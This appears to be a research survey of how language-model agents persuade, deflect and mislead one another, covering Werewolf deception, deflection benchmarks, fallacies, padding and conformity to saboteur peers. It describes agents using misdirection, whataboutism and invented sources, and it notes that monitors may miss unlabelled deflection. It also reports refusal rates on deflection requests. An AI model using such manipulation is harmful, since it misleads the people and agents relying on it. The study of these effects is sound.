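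In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried to establish speakers' intentions by asking them. In 100 eight-player games of Werewolf, each agent privately labelled every statement it made as honest or as one of four kinds of deception. The other players then judged whether each statement was deceptive. The label closest to deflection is misdirection, which means drawing attention away from relevant facts.

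| Speaker's own label | Statements | Average share of listeners who thought it deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 426 | 51.4% |
| Omission | 129 | 57.5% |
| Distortion | 76 | 35.5% |
| Misdirection | 51 | 45.5% |
| Fabrication | 28 | 40.1% |

Listeners suspected misdirection slightly less often than honest statements, though with only 51 cases the gap could easily be chance. In Agarwal and colleagues' own figures, listeners suspected omissions most often and fabrications less often than honest statements. This is evidence against their conclusion that listeners tend to miss omissions and catch fabrications more reliably.

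The data have other problems. The total number of statements is 7,320 in the paper's summary, 324 in its results section and 710 in the table above. Villagers labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive, although they had no secret role to protect. Many of them seem to have counted ordinary caution as deception. The study's approach is a good way to get at intention, but its numbers are too inconsistent to show whether misdirection works.

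### Accusing someone else

A suspect can also draw attention away by accusing another player. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured how accusations affect a listener. They collected 1,224 messages from 200 games of Werewolf between language-model agents. In each message, one player suspected or accused another. They then put 40 open-weight model configurations (anyone can download the weights) in the position of a villager who had followed the game up to that point.

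Each model rated the accuser and the accused on a scale from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly werewolf). After reading the message, it reported how far its view of each had moved. When the accuser was a villager, a direct accusation raised suspicion of the accused by 0.98 points on average and lowered suspicion of the accuser by 0.51. Accusations also helped werewolves, with smaller changes of 0.74 and 0.34.

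Accusing others probably shouldn't have helped werewolves much. They have at least as much reason to do it as villagers do, so an accusation is weak evidence of innocence. Models with at least 30 billion parameters handled this better. A werewolf's direct accusation lowered their suspicion of the werewolf by only 0.08. If they already distrusted the werewolf, its message raised their suspicion by 0.47.

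Yang and colleagues also found that models believed trusted werewolves as readily as trusted villagers. This doesn't necessarily show poor judgment. The listener could not see anyone's role and might have had good reasons for its trust, since a werewolf that has behaved like a villager all game should be hard to tell from one.

The study comes close to measuring the effect of a counter-accusation, but it groups accusations made in response to criticism with unprompted ones. Listeners might react quite differently to a player who accuses someone else when asked to explain a vote. The study also covers only models of up to 120 billion parameters and none of the leading closed models.

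### Answering a personal attack

Outside hidden-role games, models seem to counterattack less than politicians do. In *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) took 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another's character. They had five models write the reply, once as a generic debater and once as the attacked candidate. The politicians had counterattacked in 32% of the exchanges, while the models did so in 15% as generic debaters and 17% as candidates. The models usually argued against the charge itself.

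Some of these counterattacks are plainly whataboutism. One candidate, accused of embarrassing women on television and Twitter, replied by accusing Bill and Hillary Clinton of mistreating women. But the category covers any attack on the opponent's character, so it also includes replies such as calling the opponent a corrupt liar, which does not necessarily accuse them of a comparable wrong.

The rates also differed widely between models. GPT-4.1 mini counterattacked in 2–3% of cases and Gemini 3.0 Pro in 24–26%. Gajewska and colleagues attribute the generally low rates to safety training, which discourages abusive language. That is plausible, but they didn't compare versions of a model with and without such training. It also isn't clear that models should copy the politicians, who may counterattack because it pleases their supporters.

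### Asking models to deflect

In DeflectBench, Kanke asked models to deflect 80 claims, which included true, widely accepted, contested and false ones. Some prompts named one fallacy (whataboutism, a personal attack or a red herring), some let the model choose among the three, and others named none. For example, a red herring in response to the claim that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might be "The bigger question is whether Qatar should have hosted at all." Four models from 2026 produced 23,990 usable responses.

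| Model | Refused | Named the fallacy it produced | Undercut it with disclaimers | Deflected with no label or disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 51.2% | 24.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 33.0% | 1.7% | 14.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1% | 31.4% | 0.6% | 68.9% |

A response can both name the fallacy and include disclaimers, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

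Refusal depended much more on how the prompt framed the request than on the claim. The average refusal rate for individual claims ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3%, but GPT-5.5 refused almost no requests under some framings and almost all under others for the same 80 claims. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude refused more often when the prompt mentioned a political campaign or an intention to manipulate someone. DeepSeek and Grok hardly ever refused under any framing.

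That narrow range somewhat understates the claim's influence, because it averages in two models that almost never refuse. For Claude and GPT-5.5 alone, the range would be about twice as wide, at 22 percentage points. Claude refused 54.3% of requests about true claims and 38.7% of requests about contested ones. In eight responses, it declined to deflect from a claim because the claim was true. Claude's refusals therefore depended partly on the content of the claim, though the framing mattered more.

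When a prompt simply asked for a given type of deflection, Claude and GPT-5.5 refused personal attacks much more often than whataboutism or red herrings. But the prompts for personal attacks named an opponent, a fictional Jordan Ivanov, while those that asked specifically for the other two fallacies did not. The higher refusal rate may therefore be due to the request to insult a named person rather than the fallacy itself.

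Kanke also reports that Claude produced the fallacy named in the prompt only 52.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 42.2%, and concludes that they often substituted a different one. This conclusion looks mistaken, because the published refusal rates imply that Claude agreed to 52.6% of these requests and GPT-5.5 to 41.8%. Refusals therefore probably explain nearly all of the mismatches. When these models did agree to deflect, they apparently almost always used the requested fallacy.

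Models often labeled a deflection before giving it, with a phrase such as "A whataboutism would be". Claude did this nearly every time it complied. The label would warn a listener, and Kanke suggests that developers could monitor for it. But labels were much less common when the prompt didn't name a fallacy. In that case, the share of Grok's deflections without a label or disclaimer rose from 64.4% to 98.7%. Claude instead refused more often, 69.8% of the time compared with 43.8% when the prompt named at least one fallacy. An agent that deflects unprompted in a negotiation would not have a fallacy named in its instructions, so monitors should not expect it to label its tactics.

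Which deflection the models favoured depended heavily on how the experimenter asked. When the prompt named no fallacy, they mostly changed the subject. Red herrings appeared in 98.2% of DeepSeek's responses and in virtually all of GPT-5.5's, excluding refusals, while whataboutism was much rarer. When the prompt instead defined red herrings, whataboutism and personal attacks and asked the model to choose, every model except GPT-5.5 favoured personal attacks.

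Red herrings may also be preferred because the category is so broad, since almost any attempt to avoid a claim brings in another topic. Whataboutism fits fewer of the claims, and in some responses Claude objected that it did not apply because the claim wasn't a criticism. An agent criticized during a negotiation has more opportunity for whataboutism, so it might use it more often than these figures suggest.

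### Training against one-sided treatment

A model can also use deflection to favour one political side without stating an opinion. For example, it might take criticism of one party seriously but answer criticism of the other with "their opponents do it too". *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 techniques that can produce such bias, grouped into seven categories. One category, "Rhetorical Deflection", includes whataboutism, straw men and subtle attacks on the critic.

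To measure the bias, the researchers gave models matching requests about 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. A judge compared the two responses and scored how evenly the model had treated both sides, a measure called sentiment consistency. The judge also scored how directly and fully each response fulfilled the request. Both scores were needed because a model could look balanced by being equally evasive about everything.

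They then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts using reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some prompts rewarded only helpfulness. For the others, the reward for a response $y$ was

$$r(y) = r_{\text{bias}}(b(y)) \times r_{\text{aux}}(h(y))$$

Here $b(y)$ rates the response from 1 (left-leaning) to 5 (right-leaning), and $r_{\text{bias}}$ is highest at 3. The other term depends on $h(y)$, a helpfulness score. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a perfectly balanced response gets little reward if it is noncommittal. If the formula added them instead, the model could score well for balance alone.

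Training raised sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. The trained model also improved from 82% to 98% on a separate test of whether models help both political sides equally. Instructions alone were less effective. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions from Anthropic's chat interface raised its sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%.

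It's unclear how much of this improvement involved deflection. Phan and colleagues report one score for all 38 techniques together, and most of the techniques concern other things, like which facts a response includes or which words it uses. Their prompts also ask for things like a paragraph on how good or bad a subject is, so the model rarely has a criticism to dodge. Because the method compares two sides, a model that used whataboutism equally for both could still look consistent. Training made the model more even-handed, but may not have made it less likely to deflect when another agent criticises it.

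### Does whataboutism work on a listening agent?

No experiment appears to have measured how whataboutism changes a listening agent's decision. Kanke leaves the effect of deflections on their audience to future work, and *When Agents Persuade* lists whataboutism as a technique that later studies could add. Some recent work, such as *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025), still uses the 14-entry propaganda list, which has no separate label for whataboutism.

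Two studies offer some evidence on related fallacies. In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (2023), a helper agent rewrote a persuader's messages to include fallacies. The agent's instructions suggested fallacies such as personal attacks and straw men, but didn't mention whataboutism. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) includes red herrings among its techniques, but uses them to reword claims given to a fact-checker, not to answer criticism.

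*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested red herrings and personal attacks more directly, on models from before 2025. Each model first had to answer a factual question correctly and keep that answer when presented with a bare false claim. It then read up to three arguments for the false answer, all using the same fallacy. On one of the four question sets, GPT-4 avoided the false answer in 85% of cases after red herrings, 70% after personal attacks and 39% after appeals to authority. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek-V3, the strongest model in the test, were 97%, 91% and 74%.

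Red herrings were among the least effective fallacies on that set. Shen and colleagues' conclusion that models are especially vulnerable to "distraction and distortion" rests largely on other fallacies in the group, notably straw men and equivocation (using a word in two senses). The test can't show how much any fallacy contributed by itself, because the arguments included invented facts and the researchers did not test the same facts in an argument without a fallacy.

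People seem to respond to whataboutism. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites experiments by Chow and Levin (2024) on whataboutism in international relations. They found it effective, especially when the misdeeds it pointed to were recent. It made no difference which country used it, and American replies to it had no significant effect. Language models learned from human writing and might react similarly, or they might be harder to sway, especially if they are instructed to watch for deflection.

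An experiment like the one by Li and colleagues could settle the question for a particular game. Researchers could save a game just after one agent criticises another, then replay it with the accused agent answering the criticism, pointing to someone else's wrongdoing, or changing the subject to something harmless. Replays with the original reply would show how many votes change by chance. If whataboutism saved guilty players more often than the harmless change of subject did, some of the effect would come from the counter-accusation itself. Researchers would also need to run the test with innocent players, because a listener that ignores every counter-accusation will sometimes miss a true one.

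## Experiments with one persuader and one listener: logic against emotion

With one persuader and one listener, experimenters can change the style of a message and keep everything else the same. They ask a model a question, show it a message that argues for a different answer in a set style, such as an emotional appeal, and then ask again. Comparing how often the model changes its answer under each style shows how much difference the style makes. Some answers would change even without a persuader, but that should affect every style about equally.

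### Why the test has to run in both directions

Experimenters need to test both whether messages correct a listener's wrong answers and whether they make it abandon right ones. A listener that accepts every message would look excellent on the first test alone, as would one that never changes its mind on the second.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tests persuasion toward both right and wrong answers with a benchmark called DuET-PD. Of its 2,246 multiple-choice questions, 1,300 test knowledge of fields such as law and health, and 946 concern safety, where the correct answer is the safe one. A listener that starts with the right answer receives messages supporting a plausible wrong one, while a listener that starts with a wrong answer receives messages supporting the right one.

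Every message begins by asserting that another option is the correct answer. Six versions then each add one appeal: logic, evidence, an expert's endorsement, an institution's endorsement, positive emotion or negative emotion. A seventh version, called repetition, adds nothing. The listener gets three messages in the same style. After each one, the researchers ask the question again but leave this check out of the conversation history. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the appeals in advance, so the persuader can't adapt to what the listener says.

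Results from the nine models tested, all from before 2025, show why persuasion should be measured both toward and away from the right answer. On the knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 98.7% of corrections but also gave up 96.7% of its right answers. GPT-4o accepted 85.3% and gave up 51.1%. Tan and colleagues see a trade-off in which more capable models become more stubborn.

A simple calculation makes GPT-4o's resistance to persuasion look better. If a persuader argued for the right answer on half of the questions, regardless of the listener's initial answer, GPT-4o's accuracy would rise from 56% to 60%, and Llama's would rise from 37% to 50%, the persuader's own accuracy. Llama would gain more only because it started with lower accuracy, and it would follow a persuader that was always wrong just as readily.

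GPT-4o kept 48.9% of its initially correct answers under misleading persuasion. Tan and colleagues write that it kept its correct stance in only 27.3% of cases, the study's most prominent figure, but that is its accuracy over all the knowledge questions, including the 44% it got wrong before the persuasion began.

### What evidence and emotion add to a bare assertion

The table gives flip rates after three messages, averaged over the knowledge and safety questions. "Corrected" means a wrong answer became right, and "misled" means a right answer became wrong.

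| Style | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini: corrected | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini: misled | Seven smaller open models: corrected | Seven smaller open models: misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition only | 78.1% | 32.2% | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| Logical appeal | 85.4% | 40.3% | 83.7% | 73.4% |
| Evidence | 85.8% | 40.9% | 82.7% | 74.0% |
| Institution's endorsement | 84.2% | 40.2% | 83.4% | 76.0% |
| Expert's endorsement | 82.0% | 38.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
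| Positive emotion | 79.6% | 34.1% | 79.5% | 65.8% |
| Negative emotion | 80.9% | 34.7% | 81.2% | 65.9% |

Most of the persuasive effect comes from the bare assertion. For the two OpenAI models, evidence added 7.7 points to the correction rate and 8.7 points to the misleading rate, while positive emotion added less than two points to either. For the smaller open models, no appeal did better than the bare assertion on either rate, and emotional appeals did clearly worse.

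Evidence therefore strengthened false claims about as much as true ones. The OpenAI models could tell the two apart to some extent, since they accepted bare corrections far more often than bare falsehoods. But the gap between the two rates was 45.9 points with repetition and 44.9 with evidence, so adding evidence did not help them discriminate. The comparison is rough because the two directions use different questions and the correction rate had less room to rise. (In terms of odds, evidence multiplied the odds of a correction by 1.7 and those of a misleading flip by 1.5, a slight advantage for the truth.)

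The experiments may also have tested emotion unfairly. An emotional appeal can be relevant when one agent asks another for help, but it has little relevance to a multiple-choice question about engineering. The results show that emotion is weak on questions with an answer key, but leave open whether it would be weak in a dispute over who deserves computing time.

Results also varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. On safety questions, GPT-4o gave up only 12.5% of its right answers, but it accepted only 26.3% of corrections. Five of the seven open models did worse, giving up safe answers more readily than they accepted corrections to unsafe ones.

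### Training a listener to resist and to yield

Tan and colleagues tried to fix this in Llama 3.1 8B. In one attempt, they told the model to be cautious, accept correct information and avoid being swayed by information that might be wrong. In the others, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. One version rewarded the model only for refuting misleading messages, while the other, Holistic DPO, also rewarded it for accepting corrections.

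| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge: corrected | Knowledge: misled | Safety: corrected | Safety: misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Cautious instruction | 98.6% | 94.8% | 87.3% | 81.1% |
| Trained only to resist | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Holistic DPO | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

A model trained only to resist persuasion rarely changed its answers, even when corrected. Holistic DPO raised accuracy under misleading persuasion on safety questions from 4.2% to 76.5%, and the model still accepted corrections almost as often as before. Part of the gain came because the trained model answered more questions correctly before any persuasion (89%, up from 72%).

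Training helps far less on knowledge questions than on safety questions. With the persuader that is right half the time, the trained model would reach 52% accuracy on knowledge, against 50% for the original, and 87% on safety, against 48%. This may be because the right answer to a safety question is always the safe one, so a model can learn to accept arguments for safe answers and reject arguments for unsafe ones without getting better at judging arguments. It can't use that shortcut on questions about law or chemistry.

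### Arguments that contain fallacies

*How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (2023), an early study of persuasion between models, examined the quality of arguments rather than their style. It introduced the LOGICOM benchmark, in which a GPT-3.5 persuader debates a controversial claim with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for up to ten rounds. The 200 claims come in opposing pairs, such as that declawing a cat should be legal and that it should be illegal.

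The persuader argued each claim alone, with a helper model that rewrote its messages to include fallacies, and with a helper model that rewrote them to be fair and convincing. The fair helper was a control, because editing by a second model might in itself improve the messages. Each debate ran three times, and another model decided whether the listener had come to agree.

GPT-3.5 agreed in 29% of debates when the persuader argued alone and in 37% when it used fallacies. GPT-4 agreed in 37% and 67%, respectively. Having a fair helper did not explain the gap. On average, the persuader that used fallacies won over GPT-4 on 28% of claims where the persuader with the fair helper failed, while the reverse happened on only 0.8%.

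The study is often summarised by its headline claim that fallacies convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often and GPT-4 69% more often. The later version of the paper repeats these figures, but the success rates above give increases of 28% and 81%. It is also unclear how many of the agreements were changes of mind. Only 16% of GPT-3.5's debates and 20% of GPT-4's went from disagreement to agreement. Both figures are lower than any of the success rates, which may therefore include listeners that agreed from the start.

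The result is also hard to read as a weakness for bad logic because the helper's list of suggested fallacies included "False information". A persuader that is allowed to invent facts, even one whose reasoning is otherwise sound, has an obvious advantage over one that has to be fair.

Later work found that the weakness varies greatly between models. Shen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 resisted fallacies better overall than GPT-4. They also had both models write arguments and a third model judge whether these were logically sound. When the models had to defend a false answer to a factual question, only 24.6% of DeepSeek-V3's arguments and 9.0% of GPT-4's were judged sound.

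In DuET-PD, a model in much the same position wrote the "logical" appeals for wrong answers, so many of them probably contained invented evidence or faulty reasoning. These appeals still worked better on the OpenAI models than emotional ones did.

### Reasoning before answering, and showing the reasoning

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects the persuader and the listener. The study paired seven models, three of which could be run with the reasoning on or off. The persuaders argued for a wrong answer to factual questions that the listener had answered correctly, or for a different stance on 1,000 debatable claims.

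On the factual questions, listeners that reasoned first adopted the wrong answer less often. Reasoning lowered the rate by 7.8% on average when the persuader sent only its finished message, and by 29.7% when it also sent its own reasoning. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step also helped slightly.

None of these tests included an attempt to correct a wrong answer, so we can't tell whether reasoning makes a listener better at judging messages or just more attached to its first answer. The same gap affects the evidence for the defence that Zhao and colleagues propose, a prompt that tells the listener to examine a message's logic and look for unsupported claims. The prompt made listeners harder to mislead, but so did the training that left Llama almost impossible to correct.

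Persuaders did better when they showed their reasoning. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues first compared messages with and without it. The wrong answer won in 46.3% of cases with the finished message alone and in 65.8% with the reasoning attached. They call this a 19% relative improvement, but it is a rise of 19.5 percentage points, or 42% in relative terms. They then replaced the reasoning with other text.

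| What the persuader added to its message | Listener adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Its own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Mismatched reasoning from another model | 32.4% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the persuader's success to the coherence of its reasoning, not merely to its presence or length. But meaningless padding produced 82% of the gain, which suggests otherwise. Still, listeners don't ignore content altogether. In the last row, mismatched reasoning hurt the persuader's case more than no reasoning did, perhaps because it contradicted the message.

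They also examined one listener's attention, the weights that determine how much each piece of earlier text contributes to the next computation. A short, confident assertion received an average score of 11.1%, while the longer passage of supposed reasoning received 0.39%. This fits the idea that confidence matters more than argument, but it is a single case. If the scores are averages per word, a passage about 28 times as long as the assertion would receive the same total attention.

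Persuasion could also pass along a chain of models. In some chains, model A had more success changing C's answer by persuading B, which then persuaded C, than by arguing with C directly. In others, the influence weakened along the chain.

### Moral debates between agents with personas

Emotion should have a better chance of persuading in moral disputes than on factual questions, which leave little room for it. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) took 131 relationship disputes that divided human readers from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Two agents debated each dispute for up to five rounds, arguing over who was to blame. They had different personas, defined by traits such as age, country, politics and personality. Each agent was both persuader and listener, and rated the blame on a five-point scale after its turn.

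Even here, logical argument dominated for every kind of persona, in both GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. All three of Aristotle's appeals weakened over a debate, emotional appeals the most and logical ones the least. The agents also became more confident in their ratings, whether or not they had changed them.

Agents with a libertarian-left persona won most often and reached agreement most often. They also used more emotional appeals than authoritarian personas, which relied more on credibility. These results don't show that emotion works in moral debates, because Liu and colleagues count a win whenever an agent's final answer matches its own first answer. An agent can win without persuading anyone, and both agents win if neither changes its answer.

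The persona may also have argued for a position the model already favoured. With no persona, GPT-4o blamed the person telling the story less than with any group of personas, and among the political groups, the libertarian-left personas came closest to that level of blame. Llama 4 shows the opposite pattern, so this explanation can't account for its results. Liu and colleagues didn't rerun the debates without the emotional appeals, so we don't know whether they had any effect.

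### The listener matters more than the speaker

The largest comparison of speakers and listeners, *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026), tested seven open-weight models from four families, with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models classified texts as positive or negative, classified texts as sarcastic or not, and answered yes-or-no common-sense questions. When two models disagreed, one read the other's answer and explanation and then answered again.

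Instead of counting flips, Laustsen and colleagues ran each judgment ten times and measured how far the probability moved. For a listener that hears an argument for the label $y$, the shift is

$$\Delta = P(y \text{ after the message}) - P(y \text{ before it})$$

If a listener calls a text sarcastic in two runs out of ten by itself and in nine out of ten after the message, the shift is 0.7. Positive shifts count as influence. If the shift is negative, the message has backfired and made the listener surer of its own answer. (When a listener gives both labels in different runs, the researchers test each direction and add the positive shifts.)

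Influence scores were above 0.5 in most pairings and depended more on the listener than on the speaker. Average scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 across listeners and 0.10 across speakers. The relative influence of speaker and listener may be different in bargaining, where both sides shape the outcome.

Listeners that were more certain, meaning more consistent across repeated runs, tended to be easier to persuade (a rank correlation of 0.61 across models and tasks). In the sarcasm test, Gemma 27B gave the same label in all ten runs for 98% of the texts, yet it had the highest susceptibility of all, at 0.89. It chose one label for over 90% of the texts, although the two labels were about equally common in the data, so its consistency reflected a habit of choosing that label more than knowledge of the right answer.

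Model size did not predict the outcome either. Small Gemma and Llama models persuaded larger models in the same family at least as well as the larger models persuaded them, but small Qwen models had little success persuading the large one. Messages from smaller models also backfired more strongly. Overall, messages backfired in about 15% of cases on sarcasm, 12% on common sense and 7% on sentiment.

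This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that weaker models were easier to persuade, but the difference in tasks probably explains it. Their study used factual questions that the listener had answered correctly, and a stronger model is likely to know more about the subject of such a question. Knowledge helps much less in deciding whether a short comment is sarcastic. Both studies found that the choice of listener mattered more than the choice of speaker.

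*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026), a third study, fits the same pattern. It had GPT-4o try to persuade three smaller models to accept controversial claims they initially opposed. On a 100-point scale of agreement, GPT-4o moved Llama 3.1 8B by 3 points on average, Qwen2.5 7B by 10 and Phi-4 by 24. Training can still improve the speaker, though. Han and colleagues trained a persuader with only 3 billion parameters that moved the same listeners by 24 points on average, about twice as far as GPT-4o did.

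Laustsen and colleagues also changed what the listener saw before its second judgment. They used the sarcasm task and two large models, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B.

| What the listener saw | Llama influenced by Qwen | Qwen influenced by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers and both explanations | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Both answers, no explanations | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Only the other model's answer and explanation | 0.53 | 0.76 |

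Disagreement without explanations influenced Llama 85% as much as disagreement with them. Similarly, repetition alone accounted for most of the persuasive effect in DuET-PD. Qwen appeared resistant to persuasion only when it could see its own earlier answer and explanation. A developer who trims an agent's record of the conversation to save space could therefore make a resistant agent easy to persuade without changing the model.

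Hearing from a peer helped most with sarcasm, the hardest task, and generally lowered performance on sentiment, the easiest. All seven models are open-weight and compressed to use less computing power, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

### Logic as the default style

Agents often appeal to logic without being told to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* examined the persuasion techniques models used in everyday conversations where a simulated user asked for information or advice. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, used a logical appeal in 68.9% of their turns, compared with 22.6% of 372 popular human replies to the Reddit posts that supplied the questions. People used more negative emotion and personal testimony than the models did.

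The gap is partly due to almost every model turn containing some persuasion technique, while only 63.4% of the human replies did. Among the human replies that contained one, about 36% used a logical appeal, so the models still used logic nearly twice as often.

Logical appeals appeared in 76–82% of turns on politics, marketing and simple explanations, but in only about 40% of turns on mental health, assuming the four topics contributed equal numbers of turns. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of mental health turns, compared with 19.6% overall. The topic mattered much more than the user's manner, since logic remained the most common technique whether the user was arguing, venting or asking for facts.

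When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the rate of logical appeals rose to 77.4%. Framing, or presenting information to favour one view, rose by 18 points, and the models almost stopped prompting users to reflect. The users were simulated, and nobody measured whether they changed their minds, so these results don't show which techniques persuade.

Training a persuader on a listener's reactions comes closer to showing what works. Han and colleagues rewarded their small model whenever its message raised the listener's agreement. Compared with the untrained model, it conceded more points, looked for more common ground and answered more objections in advance, while using less rhetoric and fewer social appeals. This could mean that logic works better on model listeners, but the trained persuader also received a list of likely objections and predictions of how strongly the listener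 held each one, which would naturally lead it to spend more time on rebuttal.

### Do models really prioritise logic?

Tan and colleagues suggest that emotional appeals did worst because language models "prioritise logical consistency". Models may instead respond to text that looks like evidence. A listener that checks the logic should be persuaded more by arguments for true answers than by arguments for false ones, which usually contain a flaw, whereas a listener that responds to appearances should be persuaded about equally by both.

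DuET-PD fits the second prediction better, since evidence raised the two flip rates by similar amounts. An endorsement from an institution also misled the OpenAI models about as often as a logical appeal did (40.2% and 40.3%), although naming an institution isn't reasoning. The success of fallacies in LOGICOM and of padding in the study by Zhao and colleagues also fits that prediction. So does *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), which found that rebuttals with more reasoning persuaded models more often, but that a casual, assertive manner could matter more than explicit reasoning.

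An argument's persuasiveness must depend on more than its appearance, however. Laustsen and colleagues swapped the answers and explanations of Llama 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so that each model read its own reasoning as if it came from the other. Both gave more weight to gpt-oss's reasoning, whichever model it seemed to come from. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two models argued legal cases before four others acting as judges. In all eight match-ups, the advocate with a summary of the real case's arguments won more often than the one without. The summaries helped GPT-4o more than the newer GPT-5.1, which suggests they supplied substance the weaker model couldn't produce by itself.

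The results make sense if listeners can judge some qualities of an argument and not others. They seem to notice when the reasoning doesn't match the claim, and they prefer specific support to vague support, but they often can't tell whether the support is true. A listener with no way to look up a statistic can check only that the message cites one and that the conclusion follows from it, and both can be true of an invented statistic. Arguments with better substance could still win because of how they sound, since a good legal argument also tends to sound like one.

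## One decision-maker reading several peers: style, length, repetition and numbers

An agent acting for a user may ask several other agents for their views and then decide alone. A persuader's message then arrives alongside others that support or contradict it. Experimenters can keep the question fixed and vary how many peers back a wrong answer, how well they argue and how much they write.

Ko and colleagues tested style, length, repetition and numbers with one listener and five peers. By default, each peer gave a one-sentence reason for its answer. Some peers were saboteurs, which all argued for the same wrong answer and were allowed to invent sources. The listener gave its final answer without explaining it.

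The questions came from three sets. BBQ consists of short scenes about people of different genders or ethnic groups. Its ambiguous scenes don't give enough information to answer the question, so the correct answer is "unknown", while its clear scenes contain the answer. MMLU-Pro supplied 1,400 exam questions with ten options each. The MetaTool questions are about whether a request needs an external tool, and which of ten tools fits. The six main models, most of them from 2024, ranged from Qwen2.5 7B to GPT-4o.

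The listener's instructions were to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", so a listener that follows its peers is partly obeying them. It also never commits to its own answer first. The experiment measures how well an agent filters bad advice it has been told to use, which is a little different from whether it abandons something it believed.

### From one misleading peer to five

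The table shows each listener's accuracy on BBQ's ethnicity scenes and on MMLU-Pro's science and mathematics questions. The saboteurs always ran on GPT-4o. One listener, o4-mini, reasons at length before it answers.

| Saboteurs among the five peers | Ambiguous scenes: GPT-4o | Ambiguous scenes: o4-mini | Clear scenes: GPT-4o | Clear scenes: o4-mini | Science and maths: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
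| 0 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 53.8% |
| 1 | 98.9% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 98.6% | 97.5% | 98.8% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 66.8% | 79.2% | 88.4% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 47.4% | 54.7% | 59.7% | 82.6% | 29.3% |
| 5 | 23.7% | 27.8% | 51.6% | 71.7% | 19.5% |

One or two saboteurs did little harm on the scenes, but accuracy fell sharply once saboteurs formed a majority. Still, the listener did more than count votes. With three saboteurs backing the same wrong answer, a majority vote would always be wrong, but GPT-4o got 79% of the clear scenes right. With five saboteurs, it got nearly half of the clear scenes wrong, even though the answer was in the text it was given.

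Ko and colleagues rightly conclude that reasoning does not fully protect a listener, but the table suggests that it helps when the listener has something to check. On clear scenes, the reasoning model o4-mini beat GPT-4o by 9 points with three saboteurs and by 20 with five. On ambiguous scenes with three saboteurs, it did 21 points worse than GPT-4o.

Smaller models varied in how many saboteurs they could resist. A single saboteur was enough to lower Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on most of the scenes. Gemma 3 12B resisted one or two, but when all five peers agreed on a wrong answer, its accuracy was between 0% and 8.4% in every category of BBQ and MMLU-Pro.

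The effect of adding saboteurs is hard to isolate because each one replaces an honest peer. The listener therefore gets one more wrong answer, one fewer right answer and a new argument for the wrong side.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models on MMLU, an easier relative of MMLU-Pro. One wrong peer reversed 11.2% of a model's correct answers, and four peers who agreed on a wrong answer reversed only about twice as many, 22.8%. A single correct dissenter from the wrong majority lowered the reversal rate by 7.5 percentage points, and by 16.0 points on factual questions from another test, SimpleQA. The study attributes this to what the dissenter said rather than to the loss of unanimity.

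Model size also affects how readily a listener conforms. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a listener faced seven peers, and the experimenters varied how many gave the right answer. When none did, models of up to 4 billion parameters went along with the wrong answer 27.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for models of at least 27 billion. The large models conformed less with each additional correct peer, while the small ones barely changed until the correct peers approached a majority.

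Adding peers does not always increase the pressure to conform. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested conformed, but mostly towards answers close to their own. Ten other participants often had no more influence than five, and in many cases had less.

### Stronger peers

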